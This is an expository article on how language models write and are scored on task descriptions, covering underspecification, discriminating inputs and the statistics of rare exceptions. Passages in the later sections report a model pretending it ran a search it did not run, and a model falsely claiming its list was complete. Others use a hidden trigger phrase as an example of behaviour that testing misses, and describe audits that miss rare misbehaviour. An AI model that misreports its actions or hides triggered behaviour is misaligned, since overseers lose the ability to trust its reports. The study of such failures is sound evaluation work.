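# Underspecified task descriptions and choosing inputs that discriminate between rival descriptions

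## Task descriptions written by language models and how they are scored

A task description states in ordinary language how outputs depend on inputs, for example "write the plural of the given word". It can describe a dataset, such as a list of nouns paired with their plurals, or the behaviour of a trained model. Large language models can write such descriptions from a handful of examples. A person can read and dispute a description, and another model can follow it as an instruction.

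More than one task description may fit every available example. Two descriptions can predict the same outputs for a thousand ordinary inputs but different outputs for an irregular noun or a message that contains a rare phrase. Telling them apart requires a way to score each description, and then inputs for which they predict different outputs.

### From examples to a written instruction

A language model can often perform a task after seeing only a few examples of it. The prompt (the text that the model continues) gives some input-output pairs and a new input, and the model supplies the output. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) got the model to state the task as well. Their prompt opens with "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", explains that the friend wrote an output for each input, lists the five pairs,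 and ends with "The instruction was". The model's continuation is its task description. After pairs such as "Sorry I messed up" and "I apologise for my wrongdoings", the best model continued with an instruction to translate the inputs into more formal language. The researchers did no extra training for this. The procedure is now called instruction induction, after the paper.

Judging a description is harder than generating one, because a correct description can be worded in many ways. Honovich and colleagues first used an automatic measure of textual similarity to compare each description with human-written ones. Empty phrases such as "Write an output for every input" received some credit because they sound like instructions. So the researchers added a second measure, which relies on the fact that a person or machine can carry out an instruction.

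### Execution accuracy

The executor is the language model that follows a description in order to score it. It receives the description and one new input, and none of the original pairs. Execution accuracy is the share of held-out inputs (inputs that played no part in writing the description) on which the executor then produces the right output:

$$\text{EA}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(E(d, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

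Here *d* is the description, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the held-out inputs, *E*(*d*, *x*ᵢ) is the executor's output for *x*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is the true output. The function *s* compares the two outputs, and for most tasks it is 1 if the strings match and 0 otherwise. For a few loose tasks, such as rewriting a sentence formally, *s* gives partial credit for shared words, so the result is an average mark rather than the share of outputs that match.

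In a pluralization task, for example, a model might receive "cat, cats" and four similar pairs, and write the description "Write the plural form of the given word." The executor gets that description and the held-out word "life". It answers "lives", which matches the true output, so *s* is 1. The executor does the same for every other held-out word, and the description's score is the mean of *s*.

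The most common description of the task in the 2022 experiment was "Add 's' to the end of each word," which made up 24% of those the best model wrote. Anyone who follows it literally turns "life" into "lifes" and scores 0. But Honovich and colleagues found that the executor often gave the correct plural instead, including "lives", so the description earned the point despite being wrong about that word. Execution accuracy therefore depends on both the description and the executor, and an executor that is good at English will correct some mistakes in a description, so the score won't reflect them.

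### The 2022 experiment

The benchmark had 24 tasks, from extracting the first letter of a word to translation, negation, sums, and judging whether a film review is favourable. Honovich and colleagues split the data for each task into a pool for writing descriptions and a pool for scoring them. They drew 100 prompts per task from the first pool, each with five demonstrations, and scored every resulting description on 100 held-out inputs from the second. To check that people could infer the tasks, they also gave annotators the same five demonstrations. At least four of five annotators wrote a correct description for every task except picking the larger of two animals. The researchers mention ambiguity as a theoretical limit that five examples usually remove.

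Among the models, the largest InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, wrote the best descriptions. Their average execution accuracy was 43.6, compared with 66.4 for descriptions by human annotators. Descriptions from the original GPT-3 of the same size averaged 6.5, and no smaller model reached 9.

The 66.4 measures how well InstructGPT, the executor throughout, did the tasks when it followed descriptions written by people, not how well people do the tasks themselves. Even a perfect description will score poorly if the executor cannot do the task. Every annotator described the "second letter of the word" task correctly, for example, but InstructGPT got only 34% of its answers right, even when given five worked examples.

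For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's descriptions were "Reverse the input", so the executor spelled the words backwards instead of giving antonyms. For turning active sentences into passive ones, 98% were instructions to reverse the order of subject and object, which turns "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3's descriptions scored higher on this task even though they were unrelated to it. A frequent one was "The friend wrote the following output:", which apparently led the executor to rephrase sentences in the passive.

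### From one attempt to a search

These figures and the practice of using a model's first attempt are both out of date. Later methods have a model write many candidate descriptions, score each by execution accuracy on some examples, and keep the best. Most of this work is now called prompt optimization, the search for the wording under which a model performs best.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used method that revises prompts by examining their failures. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of examples. A language model then reads the transcripts, scores and any error messages, and proposes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the batch, it joins a pool of candidates. The next round starts from a candidate that is best on at least one example, which keeps the search from staying close to the single best overall prompt. Across six benchmarks, GEPA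 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. It raised the smaller Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9, while reinforcement learning on the model's weights reached 48.9 and needed several times as many trial runs.

Other researchers have trained models to write good descriptions in a single pass. Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-MII*, trained a generator on more than 3,000 text-classification datasets and rewarded it according to how well a separate, frozen executor scored when using its descriptions. On 90 unseen datasets, a description that the Llama version wrote from 20 examples gave the executor an average F1 score (a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1) of 0.433. Showing the executor 100 examples directly gave 0.430 and took about 13 times as much text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) induces an instruction from questions and strategies for answering them,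 without labelled outputs.

In the newest comparison, *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten graded attempts by another model and write a prompt that would fix the failures. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, its prompts raised the other model's score to 0.516, compared with 0.448 for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.414 for prompts by Claude Opus 5. Even very strong models can therefore still improve at writing instructions. On a planning benchmark, Claude Opus 5's prompts did clearly better, scoring 0.581 to the trained model's 0.466.

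However, these methods maximize the score, and a sentence can raise the score without describing the task any better. Singhal and colleagues print a prompt that their model wrote for a set of hard reasoning problems. It forbids guessing, requires every step to be explicit, and fixes the form of the last line, instructions that would suit almost any reasoning test. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 0.852 to 0.908, in part by specifying answer formats, such as exact values instead of decimals. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a high-scoring prompt for a logic task about who is lying, which effectively banned the answer "unknown". The ban was incorrect, since "unknown" was sometimes the right answer, but it stopped the model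 from giving up early, and accuracy rose.

The original 24 tasks are still in use and show the same looseness. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, started from prompts that an earlier search method had found and changed them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their search lowers a quantity they call energy:

$$U(d) = -\log P(d) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P(y_i \mid d, x_i)$$

The first term is small when the prompt reads as fluent text. The second is small when the executor assigns high probability to the known outputs given that prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B as the executor and *K* = 6 examples per task, average test accuracy rose from 60.04% to 63.23%. Accuracy on pluralization rose from 90% to 99%, although both prompts ask for the plural and differ mainly in a stray follow-up question. On the larger-animal task, a prompt to pick the more significant of two *numbers* scored 66%, while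 one to pick the more intelligent of two animals scored 51%. Accuracy at picking the animals out of a list of words fell from 81% to 49%, even though the energy dropped by more than half. Zhou and Ou attribute this to an overly specific length constraint, which probably fitted little beyond the six examples.

Scores also depend on the executor. On the same 24 tasks, *GFlowPO* (2026) reports an average of 33.7 for hand-written instructions with Gemma-7B as the executor, about half of the 66.4 from 2022. The two sets of instructions may differ, so the executor may not account for the whole gap. Still, comparing execution accuracies across papers requires checking which model was the executor.

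A model may also do a task well but describe it badly. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four open models, none of them near the frontier by then, 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial rule, enough to determine the rule uniquely. When the models predicted new cases directly from the examples, they were right 67% to 83% of the time. Predictions based on the rules they wrote were right only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The written rules tended to include nearly every attribute in the data, relevant or not. This seems to be a gap in training more than a fixed limit, because after practice at both stating rules and predicting, a model with 7 billion parameters recovered 97% of the rules in the family it had trained on.

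### Describing data and describing a model

The descriptions so far have been of sets of input-output pairs, but the same kind of sentence can describe a model's behavior. Rival descriptions of a model are easier to test on discriminating inputs, which are inputs where the descriptions predict different outputs. We can run the model once on any such input and see its output, which requires permission to query the model but no access to its internals. A dataset is fixed, so if it does not contain a discriminating input, someone has to find the true output by asking an annotator or going back to the source of the data, and sometimes neither is possible.

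In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) told a model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers 10,000 times. The numbers have no obvious connection to the animal, but training another model on them can pass on the preference. An ordinary prompt optimizer working from the data described only the obvious task. In the cat case, it proposed a prompt for a strict solver of number puzzles. It named the animal in none of 20 runs. The researchers' own method named it in 18 of 20, but it had to search for a prompt inside the model's numerical representation of text and then have the model put the result into words.

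"It continues number sequences" and "it continues number sequences and loves cats" look like they fit the data about equally well. Someone who can talk to the model that produced the numbers can separate the two descriptions with a short question about favourite animals. The model named the intended animal 98% of the time with the instruction to love it, and about 5% of the time without it. The question is easy to ask but hard to think of, because nothing in a list of numbers suggests cats.

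### Simulatability

A description of a model also needs a different standard of correctness. Execution accuracy compares the executor's answers with the true outputs of a task, but a model makes mistakes, and a good description of it should predict those as well. Simulatability is how well a person or model can predict a system's outputs from a description or explanation of it. In the notation used above:

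$$\text{Sim}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(P(d, x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

*M*(*x*ᵢ) is the system's output, whether or not it is correct, and *P*(*d*, *x*ᵢ) is the output predicted by someone who has read the description. If the "true outputs" in a dataset are the model's outputs, and the executor makes the predictions, the two formulas are the same. Otherwise they can rank descriptions in opposite orders. Suppose a film-review classifier labels every review containing the word "not" as negative. For the review "not bad at all", the description "judges whether the review is favourable" leads to the true answer but a wrong prediction of the classifier's output. The description "negative whenever 'not' appears" leads to the wrong answer but a correct prediction.

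*Self-CTRL* (2026) gives a similar example from safety testing, in which a model refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate description of it is very useful because it lets an outsider predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer. Simulatability does not require the description to match the process inside the model. Researchers call that separate property faithfulness.

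Early studies measured simulatability with human volunteers. Language models now often take their place, which brings back the problem of executors that know too much. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where the classifier was wrong half of the time. A predictor that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. Given only the task and the class names, the predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors on those datasets. Adding explanations of the classifier changed the scores little. A predictor may therefore score 0.7 without any help from the description, so the useful measure is its gain over the same predictor without one, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports.

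## Why different descriptions fit the same observed behaviour

Two task descriptions are rivals when both fit everything observed so far but they predict different outputs for some other input. If *h*(*x*) is the output that description *h* predicts for input *x*, the disagreement region of two descriptions is the set of inputs on which their predictions differ:

$$D(h, h') = \{x : h(x) \neq h'(x)\}$$

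Two descriptions of a task can both fit an observation only if they require the same output for its input. Someone can therefore collect thousands of observations on such inputs without learning which description is right. If the two descriptions require the same output for every input, they are paraphrases, like "write the plural" and "give the plural form".

In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words that contain the letter T, or to list the three-letter words. For the input "The tea is sweet", the first description gives "The, tea, sweet" and the second gives "The, tea". The two descriptions give different outputs for most English sentences, so a second example would probably settle which one is meant, but other rival descriptions differ on far fewer inputs.

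### A function with an exception

Consider a function that takes the name of a country and returns its capital, but returns "undefined" for any country in South America. (A benchmark for describing functions automatically contains functions of this sort.) Here are four descriptions of it, with their predictions for six countries:

| Input | Capital, no exception | Except South America | Except countries with Spanish as an official language | Except the Americas |
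|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Peru | Lima | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Brazil | Brasília | undefined | Brasília | undefined |
| Spain | Madrid | Madrid | undefined | Madrid |
| Mexico | Mexico City | Mexico City | undefined | undefined |
| Canada | Ottawa | Ottawa | Ottawa | undefined |

The output for France fits all four descriptions. The output for Peru, "undefined", rules out only the first.

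The United Nations has 193 members, 12 of them in South America. About 72% of random sets of five members contain no South American country, and "returns the capital" fits all five examples in those sets. About 34% contain no country that is in the Americas or has Spanish as an official language, and all four descriptions fit those sets. A person who saw France, Kenya, Japan, Norway and Egypt would write "returns the capital" and have no reason to consider the other three descriptions.

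### How rival descriptions differ

Some rival descriptions differ in breadth. "Except the Americas" excludes every country that "except South America" excludes, plus 23 more. The two descriptions disagree only on those 23 countries, so no number of examples from South America can separate them.

Other rival descriptions use different features that tend to occur together. Nine of the 12 South American countries have Spanish as an official language (counting those where it is official only in practice), so a rule about continent and a rule about language usually give the same answer there. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) deliberately builds such pairs of rules. In one pair, the label could depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or whether the sentence begins with "The". In another, the rule is either to add two more copies of a token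 or to double the number of tokens. Two tokens become four under both rules, but one token becomes three under the first and two under the second.

A description can also leave out an exception, in which case it disagrees with the correct description only on the exceptional inputs. "Returns the capital" is right for 181 of the 193 countries, and "add 's'" is right for most English nouns but not for "box" or "child".

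Leaving out a trigger is logically the same mistake, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a function returns the right capital for every country unless the request contains the words "for my records", in which case it returns "undefined". A tester looking at a list of countries might think to check for exceptions by continent or language, but nothing in the list would lead them to that phrase. There are also far more possible inputs, since they now include every way of wording the request. A tester who enters only bare country names will never try an input in the disagreement region.

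### The term "underspecification"

A problem is underspecified when the available information allows several solutions. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists had already described underspecification as a common feature of human language. The usual source for the term in machine learning is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It compares underspecification to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on the usual kind of held-out data.

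D'Amour and colleagues varied choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Test performance stayed the same, but the resulting models behaved differently on stress tests, which probe a model with specially designed inputs. D'Amour and colleagues credit earlier work on the same idea under the names "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity".

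D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the wrong feature helps on the training data. In one case they cite, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. In an underspecified problem, a model that uses the right features scores as well as models that use the wrong ones, so comparing scores does not identify it.

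Examples may fit more than one written description, as with the five capitals, and a description may itself allow more than one output for the same input. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses "underspecified" in the second sense, for prompts that omit an important requirement and so allow several inconsistent behaviours.

### Do five examples settle the matter?

Honovich and colleagues argue that five examples were usually enough for people to identify their tasks, but the choice of examples helped. For film reviews, every set of five contained at least two reviews with each label. For sentence similarity, every set included a pair with the lowest score and a pair with the highest. For picking the cause out of two sentences, the researchers randomized the sentence order, so "copy the first sentence" would rarely fit all five examples. These precautions rule out rival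 descriptions that the researchers could foresee, but researchers can't guard against an exception they don't know about.

In their subtraction task, more examples from the same dataset would not show which description is right. The answer is always the larger number minus the smaller one, and the reference description is "Subtract the second number from the first." That description is right only if the larger number always comes first, in which case "subtract the smaller number from the larger" fits the whole dataset equally well. An input such as "10 32" would distinguish the two descriptions, but the dataset would then contain no such input.

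For more complex tasks, Honovich and colleagues suggest giving more than five examples. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show when this should work. In a controlled experiment, the task is to add, subtract or multiply two numbers modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after division by 17). The true rule is addition. The example (0, 0) → 0 fits all three rules. The evidence for the true rule *t*\* over a competitor *t* after *N* examples is:

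$$S_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(y_n \mid x_n, t^*)}{p(y_n \mid x_n, t)}$$

Each term compares how probable the observed output *y*ₙ is under the two rules. For (0, 0) the probabilities are equal, so the term is log 1 = 0. The researchers allowed 5% of outputs to be wrong, so on an input where all three rules give different answers, the correct output has probability 0.95 under the true rule and about 0.003 under a competitor. Averaged over correct and wrong outputs, such an example adds 5.41 to the sum. If a share *λ* of the *N* examples are of this kind and the rest are (0, 0), the expected evidence is 5.41*λN*.

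With *λ* = 0, the sum stays at zero after any number of examples. With *λ* = 0.25, an ideal reasoner gives the wrong rules a combined probability of 0.50 after one example, 0.08 after eight, and about one in a hundred million after 64. Ruling out the wrong rules therefore depends on how many examples fall in the disagreement region. For "returns the capital" against "except South America", that region contains 12 of 193 countries, or about 6%.

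Tong and colleagues also tested this on language models, which had to complete pairs of countries and sports. Some sets of examples were ambiguous, fitting several possible links between country and sport, while others identified a single link. With two, four and eight ambiguous examples, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 27%, 27% and 20% of the time. With the same numbers of identifying examples, it was right 42%, 54% and 60% of the time. Adding ambiguous examples did help a smaller model when the pairs were companies and people, raising its accuracy from 74% to 82%, though adding identifying examples raised it from 91% to 99%. Written descriptions of the link may be less accurate than these predictions, since Liu, Wan and Liu found that models often predict from examples better than they can state the rule.

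### Which rival a model tends to choose

When the examples leave the choice open, the model's own tendencies decide it. An early study measured them directly. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The models then labelled 1,200 new texts on which the two features disagreed, such as favourable restaurant reviews. All the test inputs therefore came from the disagreement region. The measure for a feature *h* was the share of test inputs *T* on which the model's label *f*(*x*) matched it:

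$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. With two labels and two features that always disagree, the two accuracies add up to 100%, so 50% means the model has no preference. The next table shows how often each model followed the feature the dataset was made for, averaged over rival features such as length, topic and the presence of certain words.

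| Task | Intended feature | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Sentiment | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Whether one sentence implies the other | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Whether the answer is yes | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Online comments | Whether the comment is toxic | 45.8% | 45.9% |

The original GPT-3 and InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) both strongly preferred sentiment. On sentence pairs and questions, GPT-3 leaned towards shallower features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while InstructGPT leaned towards the intended task. Si and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's training to follow instructions may have included similar tasks. If so, a model's choice reflects the tasks people usually set, which helps with ordinary tasks but hurts with unusual ones.

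The researchers then replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted the rival feature and contradicted sentiment. When the rival was topic, the share of test inputs on which text-davinci-002 followed sentiment fell from 92.4% to 0.7%. When the rival was the final punctuation mark, it fell only from 99.1% to 98.0%. A model may therefore keep using a description that a discriminating example has logically ruled out.

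These models are long out of date, and later studies have asked newer ones to state the hypotheses themselves. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles for which every valid answer could be listed, and collected as many answers from each model as the list contained. In one puzzle, the answer is a logical formula that relates a trait in two parents to an outcome. On the hardest version, at least 96% of the valid formulas from each of the seven models used three operators or fewer, and no model found a valid formula with four or five.

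This result shows a clear preference for short hypotheses, but it overstates how many rivals the models missed. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different functions, so many of the long formulas make the same predictions as short ones. A puzzle about reconstructing stacks of blocks from a top view gives better evidence, because different answers are different objects. When there were 125 valid answers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 proposed only valid ones but found 75%, 65% and 79% of them, because they repeated some answers. A model's statement that its list is complete is also unreliable. In another test, GPT-4o stopped after 9 of 40 valid formulas, although its reasoning stated that it had covered them all.

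In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, to explain observations about invented categories. The models' hypotheses often explained every observation but were not the simplest that could. In the paper's illustration, "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" are used instead of "all rodents are mammals". This finding is compatible with the previous one, though they seem opposed. Each narrow rule is as short as the general one, so a model can prefer short statements and still use more of them than necessary.

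For the capital function, this suggests that a model will very probably write "returns the capital" if it has seen no outputs for South American countries. After seeing "undefined" for Peru and Chile, it might describe the exception by continent or language, or just list the two countries.

### When the executor repairs a description

Even a test set that contains discriminating inputs may fail to separate two descriptions if the executor doesn't follow them literally. An executor told to add "s" to "box" may write "boxes", as the one in the 2022 experiment wrote "lives". What affects the score is where the executor's outputs differ:

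$$D_E(h, h') = \{x : E(h, x) \neq E(h', x)\}$$

*E*(*h*, *x*) is again the executor's output. Read literally, "add 's'" and "write the plural" give different outputs for "box", "life" and "child". If the executor gives the correct plural under both descriptions, none of these words is in *D*ᴱ, and the wrong description scores as well as the right one.

The executor can repair a description only by using what it already knows. Suppose a function returns a country's capital, except that it returns "undefined" for South American countries. If the description is just "returns the capital", the executor has no reason to answer "undefined" for Peru, so the omission will lower the score as soon as the test includes a South American country. Repair therefore mostly hides errors about familiar tasks, and much less often hides a missing arbitrary exception.

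In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models often met requirements that their prompts left out. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). They wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements and checked whether the outputs also met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather. The gap arises because a model can guess a general convention more easily than a special case. That reason still applies, though current figures may differ because the models tested were Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

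Yang and colleagues studied missing instructions, whereas "add 's'" is a wrong one. Si and colleagues told text-davinci-002 to label reviews by their final punctuation mark and gave it examples that fitted this rule, but it still followed sentiment on 85% of the inputs where sentiment and punctuation implied different labels. An executor that overrides instructions in this way would make a correct description look wrong. By contrast, the 2022 executor took "Reverse the input" so literally that it did not produce antonyms. It therefore helps to check the executor's actual outputs on some inputs where the literal reading of the description gives an unusual answer.

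How a model repairs an underspecified description also varies between versions. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that is easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write it than the May version. A description that relies on the executor's repairs can therefore score lower after a model update, even if the description and test set stay the same.

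## What average accuracy on typical inputs can and cannot detect

Most tests of a task description use typical inputs, which come from the same distribution as everyday examples. The average score on these inputs shows how often the description will be wrong in everyday use. It is less useful for choosing between rival descriptions, because two descriptions that disagree on few inputs must have similar scores.

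### How far apart two scores can be

Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and the executor always gives the same output for the same description and input. Let *A*(*h*) be the execution accuracy of description *h* over all typical inputs. Inputs where both descriptions lead to the right output, or both to a wrong one, cancel out when we subtract one score from the other:

$$A(h) - A(h') = P(\text{only } h \text{ is right}) - P(\text{only } h' \text{ is right})$$

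When only one description is right, the executor's two outputs must differ, so the input lies in *D*ᴱ(*h*, *h*′). The two events on the right-hand side cannot happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most the probability of that region. Their difference cannot exceed their sum, which gives the bound:

$$|A(h) - A(h')| \le P\big(x \in D_E(h, h')\big)$$

If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger "for my records", a description that leaves out the trigger but is otherwise right scores 99.999%.

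Similar scores do not imply a small region, however, because each description may be right on part of it. Take the capital function with its South American exception, and suppose the executor follows each description literally:

| Description | Countries it gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, except South America | 0 of 193 | 100% |
| Capital, no exception | 12 | 93.8% |
| Capital, except countries with Spanish as an official language | 14 | 92.7% |
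| Capital, except the Americas | 23 | 88.1% |

The second and third descriptions disagree on 20 countries, more than a tenth of the total. One is right on 11 of them and the other on 9, so their scores differ by only about one percentage point. "Returns the capital" scores higher than both descriptions that mention an exception but misplace its boundary. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate would discard both, although either might be a better starting point for finding the true rule.

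### Exceptions that the test never samples

If exceptional inputs have probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent inputs include none of them is:

$$P(\text{no hits}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a condition holds for one input in a thousand, the probability that none of 100 independently sampled inputs meets it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A 95% chance of including at least one such input requires 2,995 inputs. For a rare condition with frequency *p*, the number required is about 3/*p*, so a one-in-a-million condition takes about three million inputs.

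A single hit may go unnoticed, especially in a large test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) calculated how this affects OpenAI's audits of ChatGPT conversations. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, with an overall 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was about 2.86 in 100,000, which corresponds to 20 expected occurrences. At that rate, a 95% chance of at least one occurrence would have required only about 105,000 conversations.

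Their main method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with an earlier model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Typical inputs suit this method because it estimates how often something will happen. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is under 10%.

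The simulation also has to reproduce the conditions under which the behaviour occurs. One behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and a larger sample would not fix those differences.

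### Exceptions that disappear into the average

South America is not rare in this sense. A random test of 100 countries, with repeats allowed, includes at least one South American country 99.8% of the time. "Returns the capital" then scores about 94%, and a reader may attribute the missing 6% to the executor, which would be reasonable because executors often fail even with correct descriptions. Honovich and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions they had checked by hand, to estimate the highest score their executor could reach. The distance from that maximum is a better measure of a description than the distance from 100%.

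Executor mistakes also make it harder to rank two descriptions by their scores. Suppose the executor gets 10% of inputs wrong even when the description is right. The right description, "except South America", then has a true accuracy of 90%, and the wrong one, "returns the capital", has 84.4%. If we test each on its own random set of 100 inputs, the gap of 5.6 points has a standard error (its typical random variation) of 4.7 points. The wrong description will tie with the right one or beat it about 14% of the time.

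Testing both descriptions on the same inputs can help a great deal. Let *X*₁ be 1 when the first description leads to the right output and 0 otherwise, let *X*₂ be the same for the second, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their accuracies. The variance of the difference on one input is:

$$\sigma^2 = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)$$

The covariance is zero with separate test sets, and positive with a shared set if the same inputs tend to be hard under both descriptions. In the extreme case, the executor fails on the same 10% of inputs whichever description it follows, so those failures cancel in the difference between the two accuracies. The standard error of that difference falls from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The wrong description can no longer score higher than the right one, and it ties only 0.3% of the time.

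Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared inputs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level:

$$N^\star = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For the South American exception, this comes to about 130 shared inputs, compared with 555 per description when the sets are separate. For a condition that affects one input in a thousand, it comes to about 8,700 shared inputs, compared with 1.75 million per description. Pairing matters more for rare exceptions because executor mistakes on all the other inputs would otherwise hide the difference.

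These examples assume that the executor's mistakes match perfectly, and the gain from pairing is usually smaller in practice. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons needed more questions than the benchmark had. The gain should be larger for two similar descriptions with the same executor, because their right and wrong answers will overlap more than those of two different models.

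Pairing does not help if the executor's mistakes are random on each run. In the capital example, the standard error then stays at 4.7 points even with shared inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs on each input reduces prediction noise. Ten runs per input would lower the standard error to about 2.5 points.

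Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons of language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging. Using either method lowered this to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends comparing models question by question and sampling repeated answers. It advises against changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, just to reduce the noise.

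### Reading the errors and scoring by subgroup

In a paired test, only the inputs where one description succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose two descriptions score 90% and 84% on the same 100 inputs, and their results differ on only six, all of which favour "except South America". If the descriptions were equally good, each of the six would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of all six favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that "except South America" is better.

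The inputs themselves are even more informative. If the six are Peru, Brazil, Chile, Bolivia, Ecuador and Uruguay, and the true output is "undefined" each time, most readers will guess the exception immediately.

Scoring by subgroup does the same thing more systematically. The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies in each group, where *w*ᵍ is the group's share of inputs:

$$A(h) = \sum_g w_g\, A_g(h)$$

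The description "returns the capital" scores 0% for countries in South America and 100% for countries everywhere else. If we group the countries by language instead, it scores 55% for those with Spanish as an official language and 98% for the rest. The description fails for some Spanish-speaking countries, but language is probably not the right boundary, since the description would score 0% on one side of a correct boundary.

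A random sample of 100 countries includes only about six from South America, so a tester might draw ten from every continent. The subgroup scores are then more precise, and weighting them by each continent's real share of countries recovers the overall accuracy. Williams and colleagues suggest similarly sampling more of the conversations likely to cause rare misbehaviour, then correcting for the imbalance.

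A combined rate can hide opposite changes in the categories it covers. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the reported rate of hateful output rose from 17.8 to 39.0 cases per 100,000 replies, while help with violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9.

Subgroup scores depend on choosing the right groups, and people are unlikely to think of grouping inputs by a trigger such as "for my records". Trying many groupings also produces some low scores by chance, so any one low score needs stronger evidence.

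### Estimating a rare event in stages

Engineers face the same sampling problem when they estimate how often a bridge or dam will fail. One of their solutions, subset simulation, replaces a single rare event with a series of more common ones, each contained in the one before. If *F*₁ contains *F*₂, and so on down to the rare event *F*ₘ, then:

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(F_j \mid F_{j-1})$$

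An event with probability one in 10,000 is split into four steps, each with probability one in ten, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate each probability.

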